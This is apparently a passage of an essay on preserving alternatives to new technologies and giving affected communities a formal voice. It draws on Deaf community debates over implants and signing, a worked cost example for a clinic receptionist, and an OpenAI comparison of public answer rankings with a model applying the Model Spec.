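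Keeping an alternative available protects people who decline the technology and people who later want to stop using it. But alternatives such as small signing schools and human receptionists get more expensive per person as fewer people use them. If a clinic's receptionist costs $40,000 a year, that is $100 per patient when 400 rely on her, but $2,000 when only 20 do. The clinic will be most tempted to let her go when those 20 patients have no other option. If it keeps her, the other patients pay for a service they don't use, which stops being reasonable at some point as fewer people rely on her.

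The second option also has to be good enough to use. A child who sees signing for an hour a week doesn't have a second language to fall back on, and Helen won't keep her memory in practice by learning one name a year. Keeping the option usable can mean years of lessons that turn out to be unnecessary for families, and it means some awkward pauses every week for Helen to preserve an ability she may never want again.

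A formal role for affected communities would answer a complaint the National Association of the Deaf has made since 1991. A regulator could reserve seats for Deaf people on the panels that review treatments for deafness, and require the panels to answer their objections in writing. Deaf members would probably ask about signing, which the 1995 panel of the National Institutes of Health hardly considered. But someone has to choose the representatives, and Deaf people range from campaigners who reject childhood implants to recipients who are grateful for theirs. Consultation can also delay a useful treatment. And representatives may defend the community's survival when the question is one child's welfare, which is a reason to keep them out of individual families' decisions.

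AI companies have tried wider consultation in a weaker form. OpenAI compared the public's rankings of possible answers with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, and found that the two mostly agreed. OpenAI cautions that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec.

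A survey of the general public also can't replace a seat on a panel. A random sample of 1,000 people would include roughly one who was born deaf, and her answer would barely affect the average, even on a question about deafness. People who decline AI aids are even harder to represent because they have no association to nominate anyone. A company could invite people with failing memories, their friends and people who returned the product, but it would still be choosing the members itself. It would also have to pay them, show them results it would rather keep private and accept delays to some releases.
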